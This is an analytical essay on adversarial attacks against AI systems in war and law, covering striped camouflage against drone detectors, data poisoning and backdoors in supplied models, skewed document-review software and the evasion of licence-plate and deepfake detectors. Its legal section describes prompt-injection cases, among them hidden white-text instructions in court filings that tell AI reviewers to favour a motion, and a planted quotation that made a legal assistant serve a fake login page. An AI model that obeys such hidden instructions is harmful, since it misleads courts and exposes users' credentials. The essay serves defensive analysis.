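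### Human eyes, heat and distance

The British navy introduced dazzle paint in 1917 to make a ship's speed and course harder for people to judge through a periscope. It did this, but it did not hide the ship. People have even less trouble with stripes on a truck, because they still see a cab, wheels and a load bed moving along a road. Newdick notes that the painted trucks are far more conspicuous to people than plain ones.

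A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a warm engine or exhaust can stand out whatever the colour of the paint. Dark stripes may warm up more than white ones in the sun, but the truck still gives off heat. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, argues that an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the pattern. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a researcher at the British defence institute says the effect depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

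The paint can still help, because it may work before a person looks. Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike. But if one operator supervises five drones and checks only what the software flags, a truck that the software misses may get past without anyone checking it. If the operator flies a single drone and watches its camera, the paint gives no protection and may make the truck easier to spot. Infobae reports that people still fly most combat drones remotely, which limits the paint's value for now. It also reports that Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones in 2026. Software will probably do more of the searching as the number of drones grows.

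Distance also limits the paint's effect. On an 8-metre truck, for example, stripes 30 centimetres wide blur into an even grey once each pixel covers much more than 30 centimetres. The truck is then less than about 27 pixels long. A detector that can recognise a truck that small may find it before the stripes become visible, but if a detector needs a larger image, the stripes will be visible too. Covering the whole truck therefore avoids only part of the size problem that defeated the patches on RAND's Jeep.

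### How long a pattern stays useful

Once Ukrainian developers have enough pictures of striped trucks, they can label them as trucks and retrain the model. Humphreys expects this to take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the paint and make the developers start again. The second design may be an early sign of such a change. According to Newdick, developers can also train models quickly in a digital environment, which could reduce the number of real photographs they need.

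Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours once an army has a remedy, although developing the remedy and training staff can take weeks. Noticing the attack is often the slow step, because a missed target leaves no record. In this case, however, the trucks were so conspicuous that photographs revealed the tactic within days.

It is less clear which side a long series of new patterns would favour. Newdick doubts that developers could easily prepare for an endless variety. If a model learns to recognise trucks by their shape, each new pattern should matter less, but if it learns one pattern at a time, the painters can keep ahead. The painters must also repaint every truck, while developers can send one update to every drone that uses the model.

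Newdick suggests that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But this would create a new weakness. Civilian vehicles use some of the same roads, and anyone could paint stripes on one. Carmakers already use similar patterns to disguise test vehicles. It would be safer to train a model to recognise trucks despite their stripes than to treat stripes as proof that a truck is hostile.

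### Tyres on parked aircraft

Around August 2023, Russian forces began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of parked bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August shows tyres on a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base. *TWZ*, a defence news site, suggested that they were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with stored images.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" during a discussion of AI models and their data. She explained that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. Newdick treats her remarks as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. They are good evidence that a senior US official considered the method technically plausible, but she did not report that any weapon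 had missed an aircraft because of it.

An image-matching system does not have to use machine learning, since it can measure how closely the view fits a stored picture. Tyres could interfere with either kind of system by changing the aircraft's outline and surface. They are cheap, and a crew can rearrange them after the enemy updates its pictures. They do not protect against a weapon that flies to known coordinates without having to recognise anything.

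### Whether paint counts as an adversarial attack

If Russian forces painted the trucks to make a model miss them, the painted trucks are adversarial examples, because the term depends on why the change was made. Painting them was also a physical attack, even if nobody calculated the pattern. The stripes are not an adversarial patch, because nothing suggests that anyone optimised them against a detector.

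Zhang and colleagues define adversarial attacks more narrowly, as AI-based techniques for fooling classifiers, so they would probably count ordinary paint among the simpler alternatives. Under their definition, the trucks and tyres support their prediction that armies will prefer cheap, practical methods, while under the broader one the same facts show that adversarial attacks have already reached the battlefield. An assessor should therefore check which definition is behind any claim that such attacks are common or rare in war.

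Experiments on optimised patches are weak evidence about stripes, because stripes do not exploit the weights of a particular detector. The closest laboratory evidence comes from Woo and Lee's digital tests, in which a random, unoptimised pattern greatly reduced detection. This makes it plausible that stripes affect some drones. But the pattern was on the roofs of cars seen from above, and the detector was an older one that may differ greatly from those in Ukrainian drones.

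### Poisoned data and purchased models

Retraining on battlefield footage helps a model keep up with new camouflage, but it also lets the enemy influence what the model learns. In a hypothetical attack, an army puts the same mark on all its decoys. The opposing side's analysts correctly label them as decoys, and their model learns to associate the mark with things it should ignore. The army has now planted a backdoor without breaking into a computer or altering a label, and can use it by painting the mark on real vehicles. The attack would fail if the analysts noticed the mark or left the footage out of the training data. Like a patch, the mark must also be large enough for a drone's camera to distinguish.

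Other routes run through suppliers. Adhikari's team downloaded a detector that somebody else had already trained on DOTA, and RAND's researchers used public models for aerial detection and speaker recognition. That was reasonable for research, and nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the models. An army that put such a model into service, though, would be trusting everyone who had collected its data, trained it and stored it. The access that an attacker needs differs from one method to another:

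| Attack | What the attacker must control | Possible route into a military system |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Some of the training examples or their labels | Public image collections, a labelling contractor, or vehicles that the enemy will film |
| Backdoor in a supplied model | Part of the training, or the stored weights | A contractor, a public model library or a software update |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model will read | Intercepted messages, captured documents or public posts |

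Ordinary accuracy tests rarely include a backdoor's trigger, so a buyer depends heavily on the supplier. Buying from a trusted company reduces the risk only if the company knows where its data and any earlier versions of the model came from.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a 2025 review, argues that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed adversarial examples. It makes this claim only for attackers who already have access to a military network, and gaining that access may be the hardest part if the network is classified. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder who could alter the pictures reaching a model could also launch more destructive attacks.

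A backdoor may still appeal to a patient intruder because it can remain after the defenders have closed the original breach, spread with every copy of the model and stay inactive until a battle begins. But the intruder may not know whether the backdoor has survived later retraining, and would have to rely on it when failure would be most damaging.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. This is good advice for protecting stored data and weights, but cyber defence does not help against paint on a truck that fools a recognition system, or against public data that an attacker corrupted before the military downloaded it.

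### Language models as decision aids

An intelligence staff might use a language model to summarise intercepted messages, captured documents and public posts. The enemy writes some of that material, so attempting prompt injection requires much less access than tampering with the model. A captured report might contain an instruction for the model to describe a certain brigade as unfit to fight.

Instead of using prompt injection, an attacker could plant a false report that the brigade has run out of fuel. Such a report can mislead both an analyst and a model, and it looks less suspicious than an instruction addressed to software. Injection is more useful to the attacker when nobody reads the original documents or when the model can act on what it reads, as in the HiddenLayer exercise with the PDF. A military aid that only drafts summaries could mislead a commander, but one that can also redirect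 drones could cause harm before anyone had checked the source.

Errors can also enter before the language model receives any text. Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of someone saying "we plan on retreating" so that transcription software wrote "continue forward", although the recording sounded much the same to a listener. The transcript would give no sign of the change to a language model that used it. But the attack required full knowledge of the transcription software, and it failed when the researchers sent the recording by radio, because of static. They cite newer attacks on speaker recognition that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, but note that many such tests take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

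The HiddenLayer exercise and the poisoned spam filter in earlier research show that these methods can work on civilian systems, but not how often anyone has used them against an army. Confirming a military case would require evidence such as the altered training files, a trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour, or the injected text together with the output it produced. Governments have strong reasons to keep such evidence secret, and a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared causes no visible failure. The number of publicly confirmed cases is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attempts.

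## Hidden instructions and manipulated documents in legal work

Armies rarely publish evidence of attacks on their AI systems, but courts explain their decisions in public. In 2026, a Brazilian court and a US court each punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in their court filings. Parties to legal disputes also use software to help decide which documents they must hand to their opponents, and the party that runs the software may gain if it fails.

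### How a filing reaches a language model

A court filing usually arrives as a PDF or word-processor file, which stores the characters on each page along with their size and colour. A program that prepares the file for a language model extracts the characters and typically drops the formatting, so white letters on a white page, which a person cannot see, become ordinary text. The model receives the user's request, such as "summarise this motion", and all the extracted text as a single sequence. Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that nothing in the design of these models reliably separates instructions from the material they are supposed to analyse, which makes prompt injection possible.

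The risk depends on how the document is converted. A tool that works from a scan of a printed page should not receive white text, because the printer leaves those letters blank. It may still pick up print too small for most people to notice. Bush and Gray also warn that a manipulated summary may look accurate. For example, a summary that omits the weakest part of an argument can read as well as an honest one.

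### Three cases compared

In November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would start using prompt injection on courts' AI tools. In an analysis published on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker compares three incidents by whether anything inspected the document before a model read it and what the tool could do with the model's output.

| | Connecticut, August 2026 | Brazil, May 2026 | vLex, December 2025 |
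|---|---|---|---|
| Who hid the text | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Two lawyers | Security researchers |
| Purpose of the text | A favourable analysis of his motion | Superficial treatment of a claim | A false login page |
| Was a model reading? | Not at the court | Yes | Yes |
| Did anything screen the input? | No software; a person noticed odd white space | Yes, the court's system flagged the text | No |
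| Result | Loss of electronic filing | A fine and referral to the bar | The company fixed the fault |

### Connecticut: punishment for an attempt that could not work

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself sued over access to health care records. In July 2026 he filed a motion that contained hidden instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI system reviewing it to agree with the motion and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error that needed correcting. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's decision at length.

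*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court found the hidden text because the motion had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. Judge Walter Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain himself. The plaintiff then hid messages in more filings, including a greeting in which he said he hoped nobody could see it.

The hidden instruction had no effect on the case. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and according to a case summary on Mondaq, Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He still imposed a sanction on 6 August, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". In his view, a filing is a message to the court and the opposing party, and both must be able to see everything in it. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side knowing or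 being able to reply. He also compared it to sending an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror.

Connecticut's AI rule, adopted in June 2026, did not cover what the plaintiff had done. It requires people to check an AI tool's output before filing it, whereas the plaintiff had tried to corrupt the input to other people's tools. Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically and required paper filings, which let the case continue.

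A court that does not use AI on filings may still use it for other work. Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling, and AI features of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. The opposing lawyers might also have used an AI tool to read the motion, and he described the instruction as aimed at any tool a reader might use. An assessor should therefore consider the AI tools that any reader of a document might use, not only the judge's.

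The plaintiff replied that he was auditing the court. Some orders had contained only the word "denied", so he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said he had copied part of the instruction into a second filing by mistake and had added the later messages as a joke. Spader did not believe him. In an email to Koebler, the plaintiff argued that the instruction would either confirm that the court used AI or, if it did not, never be discovered.

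The first part of this argument proved wrong when a person found the text without using AI. The second part ignores the advantage the plaintiff would have gained if the instruction had worked. A genuine test could have asked for a harmless but recognisable response, such as an unusual word in the summary.

Spader also treated the concealment as evidence of a malicious purpose. This is less convincing, because even an honest test might need to be secret. The wording of the instruction and the hidden messages that followed his warning are stronger evidence against the plaintiff.

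### Brazil: a system that flagged the text

The Brazilian case was an employment claim worth about R$842,500 in the city of Parauapebas. An article by the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association (OAB-MT) says that the claimant's first filing contained the hidden command. According to the Jones Walker analysis, the command told AI systems to treat the filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents.

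The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps labour judges and their staff draft rulings. According to a statement from the labour court that developed Galileu, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), the system identified the attempt when it processed the petition. In a ruling of 12 May 2026, the judge fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar.

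The defendant normally challenges the claimant's documents, so the command would have made at least as much sense aimed at a defence lawyer's AI assistant as at Galileu. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, which summarises the ruling, mentions opposing lawyers as a possible target. But the defendant never answered the claim, so there may have been no defence lawyer to mislead.

This case is better evidence that screening can work than the Connecticut case, because a real system was processing the document. But one detection does not show how often Galileu misses hidden text, since missed attempts leave no record. *Prompt Injection em Petições e o Paradoxo da Integridade Processual*, by Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, examines both inadequate detection of hidden commands and complete failure to detect them.

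Other Brazilian institutions soon responded to the technique. In June, the Rondônia state bar suspended a lawyer it was investigating over a similar allegation (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a policy centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, describes a judge's careful use of AI as the most effective barrier. That is sensible advice if the judge reads the original filing, but a judge who checks only an AI summary may not notice what it omits.

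### vLex: a hidden quotation instead of a command

The third case concerned Vincent, a legal research assistant made by the company vLex. PromptArmor's *CaseBreak* describes how the security company's researchers hid white text in a document that a lawyer might find online. The text was an invented witness quotation containing code for displaying a web page. When a user uploaded the document and asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, Vincent included the invented one. The user's browser then ran the code as if it were part of vLex's site and displayed a false login page over the conversation. The researchers' server received any password the user typed.

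PromptArmor found that the fault probably allowed worse attacks. Code in a saved conversation could run each time someone opened the conversation, and an attacker might have stolen the data that keeps a user logged in, which could have exposed confidential client documents. vLex fixed the fault before PromptArmor published its findings. The researchers reported no victims and gave no success rate. The password theft required the user to upload the document, ask a suitable question and then trust the login page.

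All three cases involved hidden text, and the Jones Walker analysis treats them as the same attack. However, the vLex text gave the model no instructions. Vincent did what the user asked, and the harm came from the website running code in the model's answer. A filter that looks for sentences addressed to an AI system could therefore miss this text. Displaying answers only as plain text would have stopped the attack, even if the model had repeated every word.

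None of the three cases shows that a hidden instruction changed a legal decision. But the Connecticut text left a visible gap on the page, which a more careful litigant could have avoided.

Lawyers may be more exposed than courts because they receive so many documents from people with opposing interests. Spader lists an opponent's disclosed documents, witness statements and expert reports as places where instructions could be hidden. Bush and Gray add patent applications, because a competitor can submit earlier publications to the examiner and might hide text in them. They also note that US patent examiners use an AI tool to search for similar documents. A tool that only compares documents would not follow a hidden instruction, but the hidden words could still affect which documents it finds.

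### Software that selects documents for disclosure

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review. They label an initial set of documents as relevant or irrelevant to train a model. In one common method, the lawyers label further batches until the model performs well enough, and the model then sorts the unread documents. In another, called continuous active learning, the lawyers keep reviewing the documents the model ranks highest until few relevant ones appear.

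A company that must disclose documents also runs the search for them. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, noted that this may give it little incentive to search as well as possible. It would also be an unusually powerful attacker, because it can control the training data, the labels, the model and the test of whether the search succeeded, while a litigant who hides text in a filing controls only one input to someone else's model.

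In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) examined how a company could misuse that control. Their running example comes from a patent dispute between the chip companies Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in a standards group, but it had failed to disclose 21 emails from the group's mailing list that showed otherwise. Qualcomm had not used review software, but Guha and colleagues asked how such software could have hidden the emails.

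### Biased examples and labels

A biased starting set could teach the model to ignore the emails. If Qualcomm's lawyers included many irrelevant messages from other mailing lists, the model might learn that mailing-list messages are irrelevant. An employee who expected a lawsuit could also fill a mailbox with irrelevant drafts that mentioned the standards group, so even a randomly chosen starting set might contain many of them. Both tactics are poisoning, as in the attack on the spam filter, except that the attacker and the model's owner are on the same side.

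The company could also combine requests. Suppose 100,000 documents match Broadcom's request about patent filings and 21 emails match its request about the standards group. If Qualcomm trains one model on both requests, the emails make up only 0.02% of the relevant documents, so the model can miss all of them and still appear accurate. Marking thousands of barely relevant documents as relevant could have a similar effect. Guha and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from Cormack and Grossman's simulations, in which continuous active learning found most of the relevant documents on each part of a mixed topic. They call for tests on more kinds of data.

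Some harmful choices also have innocent explanations. Many systems keep only the 20,000 or so most common words in a collection and replace the rest with the same "unknown" marker. If the standards group's abbreviation is too rare to make the list, the model never receives it. Nobody has altered a document, and an engineer could defend the limit as normal practice. Poor scanning can also garble an important name by accident.

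### Stopping the search too early

Reviewers save money by stopping before they have read everything, and when they stop affects which documents they miss. Guha and colleagues tested this with two relevant documents, an email chain and a set of meeting notes, among 1,329 irrelevant emails. They gave a simple model the email chain as its starting example and labelled one more document in each round. The model classed the meeting notes as irrelevant with high confidence until about the 400th round.

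A person reading in random order would have to read about 665 documents on average to find the notes, so the software may still have saved work. But a team that stopped after 300 rounds would have missed them. The experiment used one small collection with one document to find, so it illustrates the danger but does not measure how common it is.

### An average that conceals a poor search

After the search, the parties usually estimate recall:

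**recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents**

A recall of 70% or more is often accepted. Guha and colleagues give an example in which a company holds 800 relevant technical reports and 200 relevant emails. Its software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 750 ÷ 1,000, or 75%, which seems adequate. But recall is 87.5% for the reports and only 25% for the emails, where people may have written more frankly.

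Epic Games raised a similar objection in its antitrust case against Apple. It argued that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatic email, so overall recall could exceed 75% even if recall for everything else was only 57%. The arithmetic works if all the documents produced were relevant. The other 1.6 million would then be 57% of about 2.8 million relevant documents, and Apple would have found 3.8 million of 5 million overall, or 76%. Epic's argument was about how to measure the search and does not show that Apple manipulated it.

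Validation figures can also be wrong. In an antitrust case against US airlines, the reported precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) was 58%, but only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs then received were relevant.

### What an opponent can notice

The simplest check is to ask for separate recall figures for emails, reports and other document types. In the example of the 1,000 relevant documents, this would reveal the 25% figure. The check works less well for rare documents, because a sample may contain too few of them to give a reliable estimate.

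An opponent can also ask to inspect a random sample of the documents that the software rejected. In one product liability case, a court allowed the requesting side to examine 5,000 documents marked as irrelevant. But suppose a company has rejected a million documents, including 21 crucial emails. A random sample of 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one of them:

**1 − (1 − 0.005)²¹ ≈ 0.10**

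A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the software did not miss a large share of the relevant documents, but the software may still have missed the few that would decide the case.

When a sample contains mistakes, the opponent should look for a pattern. If most of the missed documents are short messages or come from one mailing list, the fault is probably systematic. An unexplained change of method is another warning sign, because a company that is often sued can test software on documents from its old cases and learn which settings miss certain kinds of message. Guha and colleagues suggest asking the company to compare its proposed settings with those it used before and to justify any differences.

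Evidence from outside the software may be even more useful. Broadcom used search terms and depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath, to uncover what Qualcomm had withheld. Guha and colleagues expect many attempts to become "partial attacks", which hide some documents but leave enough evidence for an opponent to find the rest. The opponent is most likely to succeed when other people have copies, as with emails sent to a mailing list. A memo that never left the company would be much harder to find.

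Opponents do not always get the information they need for these checks. In a housing discrimination case against New York City, the plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its software badly. The judge disagreed after reviewing the process privately, but still ordered the city to give more details of the training. Defence lawyers object that such demands can cost more than the software saves. Guha and colleagues therefore favour better measurement of the results over full disclosure of the training documents.

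Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but less of a danger than many lawyers fear, partly because courts can already punish deliberate sabotage. The argument about punishment is more convincing for an employee who plants thousands of drafts than for an engineer who chooses a small vocabulary, since carelessness could explain the engineer's choice. The researchers also say that nobody has enough data to know how often parties cheat.

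One remedy they discuss is a model that needs only a written description of the documents to find. They knew of no commercial review product that used one in 2022. Such a model would have no starting set for the company's lawyers to bias. But if it were a language model, a document could contain hidden instructions to mark it as irrelevant. An employee could then try to hide an email without interfering with the training process and without the company's lawyers knowing.

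## Evading or discrediting the AI tools that produce evidence

Some AI tools help produce evidence, unlike document-review software, which sorts material that already exists. A roadside camera records a passing car, a forensic program flags suspicious photographs on a seized phone, and an expert uses a detector to assess whether a recording is likely to be fake. Someone with something to hide can attack any of these tools. A litigant can also cite the existence of such attacks to make sound evidence look unreliable.

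### A patterned car and a licence-plate reader

Flock Safety, a large US maker of licence-plate readers, sells cameras that record a vehicle's make, model, colour and visible damage as well as its plate. The software first has to find the vehicle in the picture and draw a detection box around it. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* explains that a car without this box has no entry in the database, so police cannot search for it later or link it to other sightings. Preventing detection therefore hides much more about a vehicle than making its plate unreadable.

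Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, tried to evade a Flock camera's recognition software on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, a motoring channel, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past the camera. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, according to TechSpot. The car still appeared in the footage because the pattern targets only the recognition software.

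Swearingen's project, noRecognition, spent a year generating patterns and adjusting those that failed. He claimed to have run about 31 million trials and found patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tested, including software used in systems associated with Flock and with Axon body cameras. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the trials were digital, with simulated printing and filming, and that the program had full access to the detectors' weights. The project's own data show weaker results than his claim suggests. On a detector extracted from a real camera, the best result was 148 misses in 240 cases (61.7%). No single pattern defeated all 11 detectors, and a car can display only one pattern at a time.

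The 31 million trials show how long the program searched, but they are weak evidence of how well the wrap works on a road. The only public evidence of that in August was one drive past one camera, a test that a wrap that works one time in five could pass by luck. Swearingen had not published the camera's alert logs, and nobody had independently checked the result.

Donut Media's film of its tests was less favourable to the wrap. Carscoops (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and that it still detected the car when the pattern covered only the body. At times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera kept triggering until the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

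The reports of these tests do not include a car wrapped in plain vinyl. Windows help make a car recognisable, so covering them with any material might have lowered the detector's confidence. In Woo and Lee's overhead tests, a random pattern on the roof caused most of the drop in the detector's performance that the optimised pattern caused.

Reports also differ on whether the system kept its footage of the car. In August, they said it did, but Swearingen later said that the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. This matters to investigators because an officer who knows roughly when the car passed can look for it by eye, and the bright pattern will make it easy to spot, but only if the footage was saved.

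Evading a network of cameras is harder than evading one. If each camera independently missed the car 61.7% of the time, the car would pass five cameras unrecorded on only about 9% of trips. That is poor protection for someone trying to avoid being tracked across a city, but a burglar may need to evade only the camera nearest the house.

A less conspicuous method is to put a clear sticker on the number plate. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell It Was A Car* describes one, demonstrated by the journalist Benn Jordan, that interfered with the software's reading of the plate but left it readable to people. The camera can still record the car's make and colour, and the driver may break laws against obscuring plates.

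### Privacy, policing and errors without an attacker

Swearingen wants people to be able to opt out of tracking and has said he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might follow the participants. His concern has some basis. KMUW's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that police officers have used licence-plate readers to stalk former partners, and that a Texas sheriff's office used them to track a woman who may have had an abortion.

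Police leaders reply that the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests that the cameras deter car theft. A sheriff quoted in Sims's *Police departments are told to call license plate readers "county resources"* said that police were trying to stop criminals from learning how to get around the cameras. Both sides have a point, because a pattern that hides a protester's car could also hide a kidnapper's.

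Licence-plate readers also make serious mistakes when nobody is attacking them. KMUW cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department, which found misread plates in 71% of the alerts that Flock sent. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* instead reports that the cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time. That is a much broader claim, because an alert occurs only when a reading matches a list of wanted vehicles.

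A camera can read nearly every plate correctly and still send mostly false alerts. Suppose it reads 100,000 plates, 10 of which belong to wanted cars, and gets 99% of them right. If 25 of its roughly 1,000 mistakes happen to match a wanted plate, police receive about 35 alerts, of which 25, or 71%, are wrong. An officer can catch many of the false alerts by comparing the photograph with the alert before stopping anyone.

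### Face recognition

A face-recognition system converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match when that list is similar enough to one made from a stored photograph. Someone trying to avoid recognition has to move the numbers away from those of their own stored photograph, while an impersonator has to move them towards those of another person's. Impersonation does more harm to an investigation because it directs police to somebody innocent.

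*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) tested disguises in real life and compared the results with earlier computer-based research. It concluded that digital changes to face images work well but do not capture the complexity of live recognition. As with road signs, a live camera has many chances to capture a usable picture. Digital attacks are more relevant where the attacker supplies the picture, as in an online identity check.

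Disguises also go out of date. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a set of styles meant to defeat face detection. Assodigitale reports that he now warns that those looks no longer work. This matters more for evidence than for a live alarm, because police can keep footage and search it again with software that did not exist when the disguise was worn.

### Searching a seized device

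A seized phone may contain tens of thousands of photographs. Forensic software uses AI to label those that show weapons, drugs or nudity, for example, so that an examiner can start with the most relevant ones. If the software fails to label a relevant image, the examiner may see it late or never.

*Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2024) tested two commercial products: Magnet AI, part of the forensic program Magnet Axiom, and Excire Photo AI, which X-Ways Forensics uses. The tests used about 200 images, as well as chats about drugs, weapons and sex. Some sexual images did not receive the nudity label, although a person could easily see what they showed. The tools also labelled some deepfakes of actors as the actors themselves.

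Sanna and colleagues described their tests as preliminary, and their abstract gives no error rates. They used difficult material, such as deepfakes, rather than images optimised to fool the two products. Their results are good evidence that a suspect might find gaps in the products without optimising images, but they do not measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

The deepfake result is not entirely a fault in the software. A convincing deepfake of an actor should resemble the actor, so a program that groups pictures by face may be working correctly when it puts the deepfake with the real pictures. The danger is that an examiner will treat the label as proof that a camera photographed that person. Face matching measures only whom a face resembles, so examiners need other evidence to establish whether the picture is genuine.

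An examiner can reduce the effect of images that a nudity classifier misses by also using dates, locations, messages sent with the pictures and searches for known files. For example, a conversation about the photographs can still be evidence even if the suspect has fooled the classifier.

### Detectors of fabricated images and audio

An expert who suspects a forgery may run a detector trained on real and synthetic material. An attacker may want the detector to make either of two errors. Someone who has forged a recording wants it to pass as real, while someone caught on a genuine recording would like it to be flagged as fake.

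In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked a leading detector of synthetic images. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.95 before the attacks. With full knowledge of the detector, they cut this to 0.0005 by changing only the last binary digit of pixel values, so the detector almost always rated the real picture as more likely to be fake. An attack built without access to the detector still reduced the AUC to 0.22.

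These results concern one detector from several years ago, but they illustrate how much an attack can change the meaning of a clean result. Suppose half of the recordings that parties dispute are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. The chance that a recording is fake after the detector has passed it is:

**0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10%**

If forgers learn to get 90% of their fakes past the detector, the chance becomes:

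**0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%**

That is almost the same as before anyone ran the test, so passing the detector is now almost no evidence that a recording is genuine. The detector's error rate on genuine recordings has not changed, and it would still catch 90% of unaltered fakes in an ordinary test.

Audio detectors are vulnerable to the same kind of search, because a digital recording is also a long list of numbers. At 16,000 samples a second, 10 seconds of speech contains 160,000 samples, about as many numbers as the small picture in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation. A forger who submits the file directly controls every sample. If the recording passes through a phone call or a messaging app, compression may remove the forger's changes, much as radio static defeated the attack on transcription software in RAND's tests. The figures for images therefore cannot be used as an error rate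 for voice recordings.

To make a detector flag a genuine recording as fake, the person it incriminates would have to alter the copy that the expert examines, and the other side usually holds the original. If police copied the file from the phone and recorded its digital fingerprint (a number calculated from the whole file), comparing fingerprints would reveal even a one-bit change. The attack is more practical against a video that has circulated online for months with no reliable original. Even then, it may be unnecessary, because a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about one genuine recording in 20 anyway. A party could also run several detectors and show the court only the result that suits its case.

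### Casting doubt on sound evidence

A party can gain from these weaknesses without attacking anything. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give to people who deny genuine recordings. As the public learns that forgery is easy, a false denial becomes more believable.

In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the system were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent subject of deepfakes. The judge found this deeply troubling because it would allow any famous person to disown what they had said in public. In a tentative ruling, she called for Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

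Anyone can say that any recording might be fake, so the claim alone does not help a court decide. A challenge is useful when the party making it explains who could have altered the evidence, when, and how the alteration would have produced this particular result. That party should also predict something the other side can check, such as a difference between the copy in court and the original on the phone.

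The wrap in the Flock demonstration can make a car disappear from the records, but nothing in the tests suggests that it can put a different car into them. It therefore does little to help a defendant whose own car was photographed with the right plate. It matters more when a defendant argues that his car was never in the area because no camera recorded it. A misread plate is a better reason to doubt a record that places a car in the area, and the court can check for one by looking at the picture.

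Judges already screen evidence for authenticity under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, but the bar is low, since the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, but held it in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. Under the draft, the challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. This would stop a bare accusation from forcing an expensive inquiry, although a poor defendant might struggle to pay for the expert needed to get past the first step.

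### Using adversarial tests for the defence

Some attacks on evidence tools are not meant to mislead. Defence lawyers have a duty to look for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, and *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to apply that duty to software. Its method, robust adversarial testing, lets the defence search for conditions in which a tool makes mistakes. Without altering the evidence, the defence chooses test cases that resemble the defendant's and checks whether the tool still works on them.

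They argue that existing checks are incomplete. Reading the source code may reveal programming errors, but it does not show how often the tool is wrong. Studies by the developer or by scientists measure errors, but on samples that may differ from the defendant's. These studies may also not be independent. The head of the company that makes TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA, co-authored seven of eight validation studies of the program and was thanked for his guidance in the eighth.

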